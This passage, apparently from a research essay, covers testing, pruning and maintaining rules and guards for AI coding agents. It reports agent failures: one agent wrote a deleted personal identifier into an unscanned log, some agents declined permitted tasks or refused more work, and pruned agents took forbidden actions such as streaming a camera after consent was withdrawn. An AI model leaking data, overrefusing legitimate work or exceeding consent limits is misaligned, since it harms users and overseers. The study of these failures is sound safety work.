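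The fixes also caused problems. The guard wrongly blocked a quoted command again weeks later. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a background job to keep agents from editing outdated files. It set unsaved edits aside, fetched the latest version and restored the edits. It did this 197 times, sometimes causing file conflicts while an agent was working. Another agent deleted a personal identifier from a file, then wrote it in the log entry about the deletion, which the secrets scanner did not check.

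Agents treat documentation as instructions, just as they do rules, so stale documentation is a problem too. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether a language model could find stale documentation by comparing the documents with the current files. On average, a single audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements, and at least 93% of its findings were correct. Nine audits with three models all missed the same 12 statements. An audit like this is a cheap way to find outdated rules, but a clean result doesn't show that every rule is current.

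### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether five old fixes still made a difference. Each test used two copies of the repository from just before the fix, with the fix added to one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
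| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Commit check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Commit check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a hard reset after a stopped rebase | Guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the real running time | Written rule | task declined | task declined |

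The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of them the failure did not occur even without the fix. The only failure that recurred was the old counts, which the commit check caught in both completed runs. The check listed the lines to change, and the agent corrected them.

Another rule spoiled the fifth test. It required agents to put off optional work when a deadline was near, and the agent read the computer's real date, which made the deadlines in the old files look imminent. The agent therefore declined all six estimation runs and one run of the first task.

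The three failures that did not recur are weaker evidence than they seem. The em-dash test removed only the commit check, because both copies still contained the written ban. In the reset test, the agent never tried the command, so the runs don't show whether the guard is still needed when an agent does try it. Only the test with the reversed decision removed a written rule and showed the agent managing without it. Even there, three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the formula used earlier for false blocks. The original incidents also involved other models, so the replay can't show that a model upgrade made the difference.

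One person built this system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements about the labels. The results come from one repository and may not apply to a team with many developers. But the method is cheap enough to repeat on a larger scale. All 30 runs together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Running 59 without a rule would cost about $7, and if none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be just below 5%.

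### Why rules accumulate

The main rule file in this repository grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped its length, rules moved into other files. A manual clean-up cut the total rule text by 32%, but the text grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions in the agent rule files of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in mass rewrites that each removed at least 75% of a file. The files then grew again, faster than before.

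Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and are afraid to delete it. The data fit this account, because older instructions were less likely to be deleted. If h(a) is the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age a, measured in commits, the share that nobody ever deletes is

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

If h stayed constant, S would be zero, because every instruction would eventually be deleted. In the fitted model, h halves about every 3.1 commits, and S is 74.5%. If people add ten instructions per commit, the file therefore grows by about seven per commit in the long run, excluding mass rewrites.

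Deleting rules by trial and error is hard because rules overlap. If two rules prevent the same failure, removing either one seems harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. Testing every combination of 20 rules would take more than a million tests (2²⁰). An engineer who knows which incident each rule came from can go straight to the relevant test.

Chakrabarti had a model maintain a prompt over 51 rounds, with and without comments recording the failure behind each instruction. Without the comments, the final prompt was 211.3% larger than a reference version. With them, it was only 1.4% larger. Both versions met only 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the reference, so the comments limited the prompt's length but didn't help it meet more requirements. In the real repositories studied, only 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

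These studies concern written instructions, which compete for the model's attention. Guards don't compete for attention, but their false blocks add up. MetaAct's accepted rules blocked a growing share of actions as they were combined.

Rules also become outdated when the software changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found references to outdated code in 23.0% of 356 repositories with agent instruction files. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examines how a new software release can make an agent's stored guidance obsolete, for example by removing a setting it depends on. A guard can go out of date without anyone noticing. If Prisma renamed `prisma migrate reset`, a guard that matched the old name would no longer block the command, and the log would look the same as if no agent had tried to wipe a database.

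### Revisions that cause new failures

Revising a rule can break something that used to work. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this "harness-level forgetting", because it comes from changes to an agent's prompts, memory, tools and routing while the model stays the same. Their system accepts a revision only if

Δ ≥ δ and D ≤ B and v = 1

Here Δ is the improvement on the current task, and δ is the smallest improvement that counts. D is the number of stored test cases that passed before the revision and fail after it. B is the maximum allowed value of D. The value v is 1 if the revised system produces valid output and tool calls.

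On a series of simulated household tasks, average forgetting was 10.94% with no limit on losses and 2.64% with the limit, B, set to zero. Final success was similar, at 63.0% and 61.7%. In a separate test on reasoning tasks, allowing one lost case gave the best final accuracy. That tolerance may suit advice about how to do a task, but a guard must still prevent the incident it was written for. Even a limit of zero protects only the stored cases.

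Revisions can also overfit the tasks used to develop them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise the software around a coding agent, using 45 tasks. They chose the best version on 10 other tasks and tested it on 34 more, where average success was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Similar methods worked much better when adapting an agent to a single unfamiliar game, but a rule for preventing incidents has to work beyond one task. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal this overfitting, because they can share a shortcut with the training tasks, as *Bad Genius* (2026) points out.

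A bad rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose a mistaken rule makes an agent run every database push twice. The stored traces of successful runs will then show double pushes, and a model that learns from those traces may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". Deleting the original rule does not remove the traces it shaped or any rules already learned from them.

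In all four comparisons, agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it succeeded more often than agents that stored it for later. The gap was largest with Llama 4 Scout on household tasks (54.7% against 26.7%) and smallest with Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks (96.0% against 92.7%). These results don't isolate the effect of old errors producing new ones, because stored guidance can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. The correlation between flawed old guidance and flawed new guidance is more direct evidence of that effect. Although it is only a correlation, it is a good reason to record which rules were active in each trace, so that an engineer who deletes a rule can find what it influenced.

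### Testing whether a rule is still needed

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that tests written rules for coding agents by removing them one at a time. It runs the agent on saved tasks, normally three times with the rule and three times without it. The tool keeps a rule if removing it reduces the total number of successful runs by at least two, makes the results on one task much worse, or causes a failure in a task that had always passed. It also keeps any rule that never came into use during the test, because the test provides no evidence about it. It deletes the other rules. After a model change, the tool re-tests every rule that the saved tasks can trigger.

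When Giampieri switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the tool marked two of four items as removable. But the tool is not yet reliable. When Giampieri planted four items with known correct verdicts, it got only two right. It kept one useless item because two tasks happened to fail more often without it.

A comparison with and without the rule can also mislead when the two results are the same. *Beyond Gain* (2026) recommends checking how well each model does without the guidance. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated running times in two of three runs both with and without the written rule. The rule made no difference, but the failure remained and needed a better fix.

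Keeping an old rule can do harm. In the *SkillForge* (2026) experiments, guidance that had once helped the agent began to interfere with its work, mostly because it prescribed too rigid a procedure.

Together, these findings support a maintenance routine:

1. Store each rule with its incident trace, the diagnosis, the model and tool versions, a copy of the starting state and a date for the next test.
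2. After every tool update, send the guard the harmful call and a harmless counterpart, and check that it blocks only the first. This doesn't require running the agent.
3. After every model change, run the original task in a disposable copy with and without the rule, repeating it enough times for the result to mean something.
4. Decide what to do with the rule, using the table below.
5. Replay the whole remaining set, because another rule may have depended on the one that changed.

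| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| The failure returns without the rule, and the rule stops it | Keep the rule |
| The failure occurs with and without the rule | Rewrite the rule or replace it with code |
| The rule stops the failure but also blocks legitimate work | Narrow the rule |
| The agent never reaches the situation the rule covers | Keep the rule and design a better test |
| The agent handles the situation safely in many runs without the rule, and a mistake would be easy to repair | Retire the rule, but keep its test |

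Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety-related instructions alone.

### Rules that almost never fire

A rule against a rare but severe failure may be worth keeping even if it goes years without preventing one. If the rule wrongly blocks an action once a month and each false block wastes two minutes, it wastes eight hours over 20 years. It saves that much time if it prevents a single eight-hour database repair in the same period.

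Re-running the agent can't easily show that a guard against a rare failure is unnecessary. If the failure happens once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs without the guard to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. An engineer can still quickly test whether the guard works by sending it the harmful call directly. The argument for keeping the guard depends on it being narrow enough that it rarely blocks legitimate calls.

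Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, show that pruning rules by task success alone can remove almost all of them. They studied 12 sets of instructions for simulated household devices, such as door locks and cameras. For each of four models, a program removed every instruction the model didn't need to complete a set of permitted tasks. This eliminated at least 94% of the instructions for every model, and the models still completed the permitted tasks about as often as before.

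The researchers then repeated the same requests but changed one condition, for example by withdrawing a resident's consent to a camera stream. With the shortened instructions, the agents took the forbidden action in 265 of 432 cases, compared with 38 of 432 with the full instructions. The pruning tests had missed this because everyone had consented in all of them. Similarly, a guard against losing unsaved edits would seem useless in a test where the agent had already saved everything.

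Zhan and colleagues propose removing an instruction only if success on permitted tasks falls by no more than ten percentage points and no forbidden action occurs when the tests change the conditions. Moving the consent rules from the prompt into a program that checked each action eliminated forbidden actions. But one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then completed only 27 of 36 permitted tasks, compared with 34 with the full instructions, because it refused more of them before the program had checked anything. When the researchers combined the program with a prompt explaining the model's responsibilities, all four models met both criteria, although GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed with one more refusal.
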